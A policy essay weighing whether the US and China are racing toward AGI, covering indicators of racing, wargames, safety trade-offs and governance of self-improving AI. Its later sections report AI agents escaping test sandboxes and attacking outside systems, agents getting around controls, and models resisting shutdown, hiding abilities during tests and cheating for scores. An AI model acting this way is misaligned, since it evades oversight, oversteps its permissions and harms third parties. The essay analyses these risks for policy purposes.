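Qian argues that Chinese laboratories can build what Americans would call recursive self-improvement without using the term, as the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax did. She doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating software work is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers have much more reason to use Beijing's vocabulary than Silicon Valley's. Some state-backed laboratories justify AGI-oriented research under the AI+ programme, and academics publish reports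 on what AGI could do for manufacturing. A search of official papers for "AGI" would miss some of this work.

An official mention of AGI can mean just as little. Qian takes an ambiguous Chinese term in the Five-Year Plan to mean AGI, and notes that AGI does not appear in the Plan's executive summary. *Two Loops* (2026), published the same month by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, defines China's "General AI" as different from AGI, aimed at goals such as manufacturing productivity rather than at rivalling human cognition. Readers of these two accounts could draw opposite conclusions about Beijing's ambitions from the same term.

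Each side also tends to judge the other by its own idea of AGI. To someone who thinks of AGI as software that improves itself, Chinese robot training looks irrelevant to the race. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's July AI conference, reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A Chinese reader with that definition might find American talk of AGI and world dominance baffling or threatening.

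Looking only for named national programmes, as the Special Competitive Studies Project did in its memo, can give odd results. A Chinese analyst who applied this test to the United States in January 2025 would have concluded that the country was hardly pursuing AGI.

Qian recommends tracking a country's real capabilities instead of its statements. That is a good way to judge how close the country is to AGI, but it doesn't reveal motive, since a country with excellent laboratories may be content to come second and one with poor laboratories may be racing hard.

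### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful if a racing government would probably show it and an exploring one probably wouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance that a rival is racing at 20 percent. The rival then publishes a plan that mentions AGI. If 90 percent of racing governments would do this, but so would 60 percent of exploring ones, the chance rises only to

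(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27 percent

Suppose instead that the rival takes chips away from profitable companies and gives them to a single state laboratory. If 60 percent of racing governments would do that, but only 5 percent of exploring ones, the chance that the rival is racing rises to 75 percent. Taking the chips is stronger evidence because the government must give up something else it wants.

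### Six indicators

**Central funding and command.** A racing government would probably give AGI its own budget and put a senior official in charge of laboratories, chips and electricity, much as General Groves ran the Manhattan Project. An exploring government would spread its grants and let researchers set more of the direction. Total spending can be misleading, because an "AI" budget may include drones and biotechnology. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but this could be either ordinary industrial policy or a step toward state control.

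**Concentration of compute.** A government racing on the software route has reason to gather chips into a few huge clusters, even if that leaves less computing power for paying customers. An exploring government can leave them scattered among many users. In spring 2026 Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute. But counting chips inside China would miss much of the compute its leading laboratories use, because they still train largely on advanced foreign chips through offshore partners, according to Graylin and colleagues. A government racing on the embodied route might instead spread robots and data collection across many factories.

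Secrecy can be a sign of racing, because a racing government has reason to hide its best methods, whereas one that doesn't mind who succeeds loses less by publishing them. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, the trained numbers that let others run them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, began releasing the weights of some of its flagships. But a laboratory can release one model and keep a better one private, and companies also close models simply to make money from them.

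State restrictions would be more telling. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. Laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference said they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Either they didn't yet know of the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than the reports suggested.

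**How a government spreads its money across approaches** is a better sign of its confidence in a method than of its motive. A government that is exploring funds several approaches and tolerates slow ones. One that is racing drops the alternatives if it is sure of its method, but if it is unsure, it may fund them all, as the United States did in its atomic bomb program in 1942. Private spending can also mislead, because it partly reflects what companies can afford. Fortune (2026) links the Chinese emphasis on open models, low costs and quick applications to tighter capital, fewer advanced chips and smaller profits at home.

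**Tolerance of delay for safety.** A racing government would exempt its most advanced work from rules that slow it down, while an exploring one could accept a delay of some months. China licenses chatbots, but its rules on generative AI apply only to products for the public, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A company could therefore keep training new models while it waited to release an old one, so the licensing may be weak evidence of such tolerance.

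The reason for a delay matters too. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. A government that holds back a chatbot to check its political answers hasn't shown that it would hold back a dangerous AI.

The way a government rewards its officials can help show whether it is racing toward AGI. Chinese regional leaders are assessed on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues. None of these goals requires AGI, and its sudden arrival could damage jobs and stability. A racing government would be more likely to promote people for getting chips to laboratories or closing the gap with a rival's best model. However, the head of a secret national laboratory could have very different incentives from those of regional leaders.

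| Indicator | China, late 2026 | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central funding and command | Many programmes and some state shareholdings, but no known central AGI project | No national AGI programme; a new task force reports on policy |
| Concentration of compute | No known move to centralise it | Highly concentrated, but in companies |
| Secrecy and closed models | Many open models; possible export limits | Leading models mostly closed, by company choice |
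| Spread of money across routes | Language models, robots, world models and brain-inspired AI | Mostly large models and the software loop |
| Tolerance of delay for safety | Licences delay public release, not research | Voluntary checks with no speed limit; officials disagree about slowing |
| What officials are rewarded for | Jobs, growth, innovation and stability | No published AGI target |

Neither column looks like a state-run race. The American column comes closer on compute, secrecy and routes, but mainly because of companies' choices. Washington directing those companies' chips toward AGI, or Beijing gathering its own chips in one place, would be much better evidence of racing than more speeches.

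### Six beliefs that make China seem to be catching up

In a later ChinaTalk essay, Qian examines the opposite mistake of seeing a threat where the evidence is weak. She begins with Dario Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

She thinks that six beliefs fill this gap, and calls them the "but China" bundle. Three concern what goes into AI:

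- China has a large pool of scientific talent, and researchers are returning from America.
- It has abundant electricity.
- It has more data.

The other three beliefs are about results, namely that China is winning at commercialisation, at getting people to use its open models, or at spreading AI through its economy. If so, America would lose the one area where it still leads if it slowed down. Qian argues that people who hold such beliefs often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. On talent, for instance, famous returnees attract attention, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

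The belief about electricity seems one of the stronger ones, because China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that China has less per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power can't make up for missing chips. The per-person figure matters little, since data centres don't draw power in proportion to population. Her point about chips is much stronger, because China would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, so ten of them would need only about 1 percent of what China generated in 2022.

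Cheap power helps China run its less efficient chips, which Graylin and colleagues' contacts place roughly two generations behind the best. Electricity alone is unlikely to make China speed up, but a power shortage might slow the American laboratories and so affect the gap between the two countries.

Experts disagree over the belief about data. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Laboratories in both countries therefore do their basic training on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also increasingly depends on post-training, which needs specialised data. She cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026.

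Graylin, by contrast, calls data the most underrated difference between the countries. One Chinese firm told him it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year. He also describes a 15-year study of 150,000 people that produced a model for predicting serious heart problems. Such data is a real advantage for medical AI, but patient records are unlikely to teach a model to write code or do AI research, so Qian has the stronger argument on the software route.

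On the embodied route, data from factories and robots could matter a great deal. But Graylin himself considers software and training, not hardware, the real constraint on Chinese robots, and recommends judging them by progress in software rather than by the number shipped. The robot maker Unitree produced between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, which is a lot, but that figure doesn't measure what the robots learned.

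Qian warns in one essay that Americans overlook Chinese progress and in another that they exaggerate it. Both mistakes come from relying on public statements and striking examples.

### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise explored how American officials would act if they thought China had started to race. RAND ran the scenario six times, and people who expected a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another crisis in the series, explains the format. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their experience, spend two hours acting as senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

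In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is roughly seven times the Bank of China's actual annual support for AI, which is about $28 billion. In the second turn, a leading American company claims that its system has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

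According to Predd and colleagues, participants had to judge whether these claims were technically credible. They wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies that build it. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American laboratories move faster, and they also suggested giving the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

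Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

RAND's Girven, who describes 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events. Such exercises can show which facts officials would want in a crisis and which beliefs would divide them, but not how likely a Chinese moonshot is or what a real president or the Chinese government would do.

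It also cannot show how well officials would recognise a race, because the scenario gives them the most important clue. In Girven's summary, China announces its programme, but in the version Predd and colleagues describe, participants learn of the decision from intelligence reports. That difference would matter in a real crisis, because a public announcement might be a boast, while secret intelligence might be incomplete or wrong.

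### How a misreading could start a race

Weak evidence becomes misleading when people count it several times. In the earlier example, a plan that mentioned AGI raised the estimated chance of a race from 20 to 27 percent. Suppose a minister then quotes the plan and a newspaper quotes the minister. An analyst who treats these as two more independent clues of the same strength would raise the estimate to 36 percent and then to 46. Both only repeat the plan, so the estimate should stay at 27 percent.

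In the earlier game with a harm of 25, a government does better to accelerate if it believes there is more than a 36 percent chance that its rival is accelerating. Here, counting one document three times would be enough to raise its estimate above that threshold and start a race.

The rival would then have real evidence to worry about, such as new export controls or a crash programme. It might respond with its own programme, which would make the original fear seem justified. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold.

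Something similar has already happened with chips on a smaller scale. Research described by the Harvard Kennedy School found that American export controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China by signalling to Chinese companies that they had to build their own technology. Urgency about chips would make a later race to AGI easier, though it isn't the same as racing.

Fear of losing can also lead a government to use force. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on another exercise, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying powerful AI. Players in a game risk much less than real governments do, so they may be quicker to attack.

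### Does talk of a race change policy preferences?

There is little direct evidence. The most relevant experiment is GovAI's 2019 American study, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and some then read one of three additional messages. The first urged America to stay ahead of China, the second warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

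Only the plain warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with investing more in military AI by 27 percent. The message about staying ahead did little, perhaps because everyone had already read about an arms race. That also means the experiment can't show the effect of race language compared with none.

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* describes an experiment in which researchers reminded some internet users in China of competition with America in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. This suggests that talk of rivalry can change attitudes, but sharing data with a company is very different from supporting a race to AGI.

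Opinion polls show that Americans care about leading in AI but don't necessarily put it first. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. A year later, a Change Research poll asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead. Most preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The pollsters didn't ask a comparison group the same question without mentioning China, so nobody knows how many more would have chosen stricter rules in that case.

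## What racing and exploring do to safety

American voters who prefer stricter rules to a lead over China expect a race to make AI more dangerous. A government that is racing has less time to test its systems and more to lose by stopping. But a careful country might use its lead to make AI safer, and a country that is only exploring can still neglect safety.

### How a race raises the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the danger with a toy model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. An actor's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has developed so far, and its safe limit is the most capable AI it could develop or use safely. AI research raises the frontier, safety research raises the limit, and the danger begins when the frontier exceeds the limit.

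Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier stands at 8 and the safe limit at 10.

| Case | Frontier rises per month | Safe limit rises per month | Months until they meet | Capability at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Race | 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 10.7 |
| Race that also doubles safety research | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Slow pace, no safety research | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

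If a race speeds up only capabilities, the country runs into danger sooner and with a less capable AI. Defenders of racing hope that stronger models will speed up safety research too. If both move twice as fast, the country reaches the same level of capability before it has to stop, but it has half as long to notice that it must. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that safety research would keep up, since competition draws both people and AI labour toward capabilities. If a laboratory replaces each model twice as quickly, its researchers also have half as long to use that model for safety work.

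In every case the frontier eventually reaches the limit, so the country must be able to stop. Racing weakens this ability, which Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". Much of safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These tests can find a problem but can't fix it, so they are of little use to a laboratory that will go ahead anyway.

Faster research also shortens the time between a warning and the next model. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, new models came every six to nine months until laboratories developed reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, and every three to four months afterwards. The newsletter's more cautious forecast is that automated research will cut the gap to one or two months. If testers found a fault that took three months to repair, a laboratory with at least six months between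 models could repair it before the next one. With a new model every month, the laboratory would have to stop work or build at least two more models with the same fault.

Laboratories have tried to tie testing to progress rather than to fixed dates. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it rose sixfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in about 3.6 months and rises sixfold in about nine. If a race raised that growth to a hundredfold a year, both intervals would halve. Laboratories would still test at every threshold, but their staff would have half the time to run the tests and act on the results.

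Racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder and can keep the strongest models inside the company, where outsiders can't examine them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal or misuse a model during internal use, and that a sufficiently powerful one might escape before its training was complete, so a test just before public release would come too late to prevent these harms.

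Racers are also under pressure to hand more of the research to AI. When human review slows the work, the quickest fix is to review less. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If such a model trained its successor, people who looked only at the scores might see nothing wrong.

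### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The country that starts the race could lose it, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but AI could make war more likely in new ways. Leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis as warfare became more automated. A nuclear power that was falling behind might even let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

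Loss of control is different because it would ruin the winner of the race too. Its likelihood is disputed. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, but such an AI could still fail to take power.

Aligning AI would remove only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and only a takeover by misaligned AI is mainly a technical problem. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change might cause one disruption after another until societies could no longer cope. Competition might also push people to hand more and more decisions to obedient systems, until humans had little influence left.

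Preventing these outcomes requires laws, agreements and institutions that can adapt. AI may help people deliberate, but it can't make a democratic legislature work ten times faster. This weakens the claim that faster AI progress will produce its own safety measures.

### Does racing still pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing is a bad choice even for a state that cares only about itself. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs twice, first to account for the dangers of a two-sided race and then to account for doubts that winning would bring a decisive advantage.

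| What the state and its rival do | Usual case for racing | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the payoffs in the last column, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet on these numbers, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends mainly on another claim, that when a state races, its rival becomes more likely to race.

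They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real amounts gives an idea of how strong that influence must be. Let r be the chance that the rival races if the state races, and h the chance that it races if the state holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2r and holding back 3 − 3h, so holding back is better if

h < ⅔ × r

If racing would make the rival certain to race, the state should hold back as long as the chance of the rival racing even without that push is below two thirds. If the state's choice would not affect the rival's, holding back would never be better than racing. The case against racing is therefore strongest while the rival is undecided, as Beijing still seems to be.

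Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's supremacy. Including it would make a two-sided race look worse, but it would also make standing aside less attractive, because a rival racing alone could still lose control. The choice then depends mainly on how much danger a second racer adds, as it does with the harm c in the RAND model.

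### The argument for a careful leader

Some people see the danger of losing control as a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country well ahead of its rival can use part of its lead to work on alignment, whereas one level with its rival might feel unable to spare a week. If the careful country drops out of the race, the first superintelligence may come from someone who doesn't bother with safety.

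Some evidence supports that worry. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Qian told Mint (2026) that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as American researchers do. If she is right, an American lead could be safer than a Chinese one, at least for now.

But the leader has to stay careful while it races. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A government that entered the race because it could not bear to come second would find it especially hard to give up part of its lead.

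A leader that builds the first superintelligence safely would also have to stop careless competitors from building their own, or persuade them to use safer methods. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to establish an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack beforehand nor do unacceptable harm by resisting afterwards. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

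Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a careful leader might run AGI development if the US government took it over. Both technical staff and senior leaders could halt the work in an emergency. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. The project would set limits on automated research and would have to make a case for safety before each new stage. Its leaders could also abandon rapid AGI development if they found they couldn't do it safely.

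These conditions make the argument for a careful leader much stronger, but a project willing to give up speed for safety is no longer driven mainly by the wish to be first. The United States currently has no such project, so the decision to stop belongs mostly to companies.

### What the companies did in 2026

According to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, AI agents broke out of a leading laboratory's test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside systems. The laboratory didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

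Companies did slow down after safety failures. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused work again in September after another agent got around its controls. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

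Defenders of racing can fairly describe these pauses as leaders giving up some of their lead. The pauses show that restraint is possible under competition. But the companies stopped after things had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves how long to wait. OpenAI restarted its largest run while other laboratories were still releasing new models.

Executives were thinking about competition. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that progress "should be slower" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether competitive pressure or better safeguards decided when work resumed. The pressure probably came at least as much from other American companies as from China, since a two-week pause uses up little of a national lead measured in months but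 can matter a great deal to a company with a close rival in the same city.

### What exploring gains and what it costs

The main safety benefit of exploring is time. A state with no deadline loses little by holding back a model it finds suspicious for six months. The slower embodied loop may also provide extra time, even if no one plans it.

Exploring also keeps a state from depending on a single design. Suppose a state studies five kinds of AI, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of proving controllable. There is about a 97 percent chance that at least one is controllable, but only about a 3 percent chance that all five are. Variety therefore makes the state safer if it tests the designs first and builds on the ones it can control, but less safe if it deploys all five because each is useful for something.

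Real designs are not independent. If Andrew Yao is right that robots will be built on large models, a flaw in those models could affect the robots too. Other designs may need their own safety methods. For instance, the method of reading a language model's written reasoning wouldn't help much with a world model that predicts movements and forces. If a hundred safety researchers were divided equally among five designs, each design would have only twenty.

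Machines that learn in the physical world can also hurt people while they learn. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that a sudden change of light or an object in the way can distort what a robot perceives. The model behind the robot may also "hallucinate", or make up something false, and act on it. A robot's mistake usually does local damage, but the committee also worries that one failure in a warehouse, vehicle fleet or production line could spread through a whole group of machines.

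Dangerous progress is also easier to miss when it looks like ordinary product work. Chinese institutions were automating AI research before they called it self-improvement, and China's licensing rules cover products for the public, not training. AI Safety in China found that the only specific AI risks named in the Five-Year Plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A regulator looking for those would have little reason to examine a tool that helps engineers train models. Companies may also be in a hurry even when the state is only exploring. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in AGI.

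Open models add to this problem, but they also have advantages. TC260 notes that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't then repair every copy. In August, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. But TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't easily check how their safeguards work. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

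A slow pace does not make up for a lack of safety research. In the last case of the toy model, AI advances at half the ordinary speed but nobody raises the safe limit. The country runs into danger after four months, just as it would at the ordinary pace, but with a less capable AI. An exploring state has to fund safety work separately, because slower progress doesn't produce it.

Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, recommends slowing down for this reason. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be around 50%. This is a personal judgement, higher than many other experts' estimates. He argues that slowing down now would give people time to develop the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later.

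### Who checks AI that improves itself?

Chinese regulators have become more direct about self-improvement each year. In the 2024 version of the framework, they warned that AI might compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added a warning about a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

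In the third version, from September 2026, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through self-improvement. The committee calls for vigilance in case the technology outruns people's ability to predict and control it. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests or broke into outside systems to raise their scores. But in the same document it calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

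The framework is non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the cyberspace regulator as in no rush to issue binding rules and keeping its influence through yearly updates instead. The regulator has since gone further on AI agents. A May 2026 policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard.

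The same standards committee has proposed eight new standards for agents. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the committee's report includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but it deals mostly with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Controlling an AI that trains its own successor is a different problem from controlling an agent at work.

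Zhipu plans to spend two years on AI that improves itself. Mint reports that Tang Jie has promised "extreme safety governance" alongside it, including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Such an investment could raise the safe limit, and his later warning about human oversight, which Li reported, suggests that he takes the problem seriously. But Zhipu's September fundraising leaves only about $2 billion for anything besides new models and self-training, so Zhipu would have to find much of the safety money elsewhere.

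American laboratories have more specific rules about automated research. In September 2025 Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI that could speed up AI research to "potentially destabilising levels". It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such systems, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. A model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities would need the framework's strongest security. A self-improvement loop would start before a model reaches the public, and these rules already apply at that stage. But the company judges its own compliance, and its researchers admit that the security measures will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

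OpenAI opposes fully autonomous AI self-improvement until there is a safe way to do it. In September 2026 it proposed common measurements of progress toward self-improvement and rules that would trigger an immediate human review. It did not want the proposal to become a system of licences or compulsory tests before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

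The US government has mostly left these decisions to the companies. Hyperdimensional wrote in February 2026 that no specific legal limits applied to what laboratories could do with AI produced by self-improvement. The newsletter argued against adding any for now, expressing doubt that policymakers could design them well. The federal framework for managing AI risk and the White House accord are both voluntary.

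Beijing probably has more power than Washington to order a laboratory to stop, but it might not know when to use that power. China relies on developers' duties, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic has proposed. A monitor at an American company might see a dangerous experiment sooner, but would still need someone with the authority to stop it.

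California may give its officials that authority. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations that include independent testing during training and state powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). To enforce a cap, officials would need to measure self-improvement independently of the companies, so they couldn't rely on Anthropic's index, for example.

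## What agreements each course allows

California would be capping companies on its own territory. Two governments that wanted to limit self-improving AI would face the same measurement problem, but neither could order an inspection of the other's laboratories. They would first have to agree on what danger to prevent, then set a limit precise enough for both to know when someone had crossed it, and find a way to check.

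### Whose AI is the danger?

Both presidents say they want AI to be safe. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two months later, Donald Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

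They disagree more about where the danger comes from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said in a November interview that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (quoted in Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). But OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with his account. A government that thinks its rival's AI is the problem will want to limit that AI while developing its own quickly.

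Governments racing toward AGI and governments exploring it also disagree about when limits are needed. A government that expects AGI within a few years may want limits now. One that regards AGI as an open research question may see no urgent need for them, and may suspect that they are really meant to hold it back.

The two governments' fears overlap most on threats that come from neither of them. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested discussing autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by AI Safety in China also worries about non-state actors. She calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing.

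### Limits that fall unevenly

Compute is the easiest thing to limit because people can count chips. Suppose the two countries banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. A cluster one-seventh that size, which is roughly the ratio of Chinese to American compute, would need almost seven months. The same limit would therefore restrict the country with more chips much sooner.

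A limit on training compute would weaken every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a training run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as much compute today. If they become ten times as efficient annually, it would achieve what takes 100 times as much. The countries in the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit, and each change would give them something new to argue about.

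Limits on compute slow the software loop more than the embodied one. Imagine that one round of improvement takes ten weeks in either loop. Computing takes eight of those weeks in the software loop but only two in the embodied one, where physical trials take up the rest. If a treaty halved the available compute, the software round would take 18 weeks and the embodied round 12. The real difference may be smaller if the robots depend on large world models.

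| Possible limit | Effect on the software loop | Effect on the embodied loop | What inspectors would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on any single training run | Holds back the largest models but not small experiments | Small, unless robots depend on very large models | How many chips ran together, and for how long |
| Cap on all research compute | Slows experiments as well as final training | Slows training between physical trials | Which chips do research and which serve customers |
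| Ban on AI directing its own improvement | Stops the loop from closing fully | Lets robots practise but not revise how they learn | Whether people or AI made each decision |
| Limit on sharing what robots learn across a fleet | None | Slows the spread of each improvement | Which updates a company sends to its robots |

A ban on self-improvement would need a definition, and what it covered would vary greatly depending on which existing scale it used. A ban based on the strictest definition for robots, which requires proof that each round improves the next, would not stop anything yet demonstrated. If the ban started at AL4, where AI leads a task under human supervision, Anthropic would have to give up or reorganise about a quarter of its AI research. Without an agreed definition, a Chinese institute that automates research under the AI+ programme might sincerely report that it does no recursive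 self-improvement.

Even basic terms are unsettled between the United States and China. Before their first talks in September, the technology consultant Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on things like "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### Slowing down within a lead

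One approach needs no agreement with China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination among companies, and eventually cooperation between countries. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* uses almost the same phrase, but support for pacing in general doesn't settle how much to slow down or for how long.

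This argument, like the one for a careful leader, treats a lead as time that can be used for safety. If American laboratories were eight months ahead, they could pause for five months of testing and still be three months ahead.

Nobody knows the size of the American lead. If it were four months, a five-month pause would put the Americans a month behind. Once the laboratories have used up their lead, they can't pause again unless they pull ahead or China slows down too. People who favour pacing therefore have a reason to favour chip controls, which might lengthen the lead. To Beijing, pacing combined with chip controls looks like an attempt to keep China second, and the *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal that way.

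Supporters can answer that an imperfect pause now is better than waiting for a perfect treaty that may never come. They can also save the lead for when AI begins to direct its own improvement, since a few months of testing would matter most then. But the companies have to coordinate first, because one that paused alone could lose its place to an American rival.

An exploring state, by contrast, has no lead to protect, so nothing in this argument limits how long it can wait.

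### Limits that both sides can check

Negotiated limits could last longer than one side's lead, because the rival would slow down too. These limits need a way for each country to verify that the other is keeping its promise.

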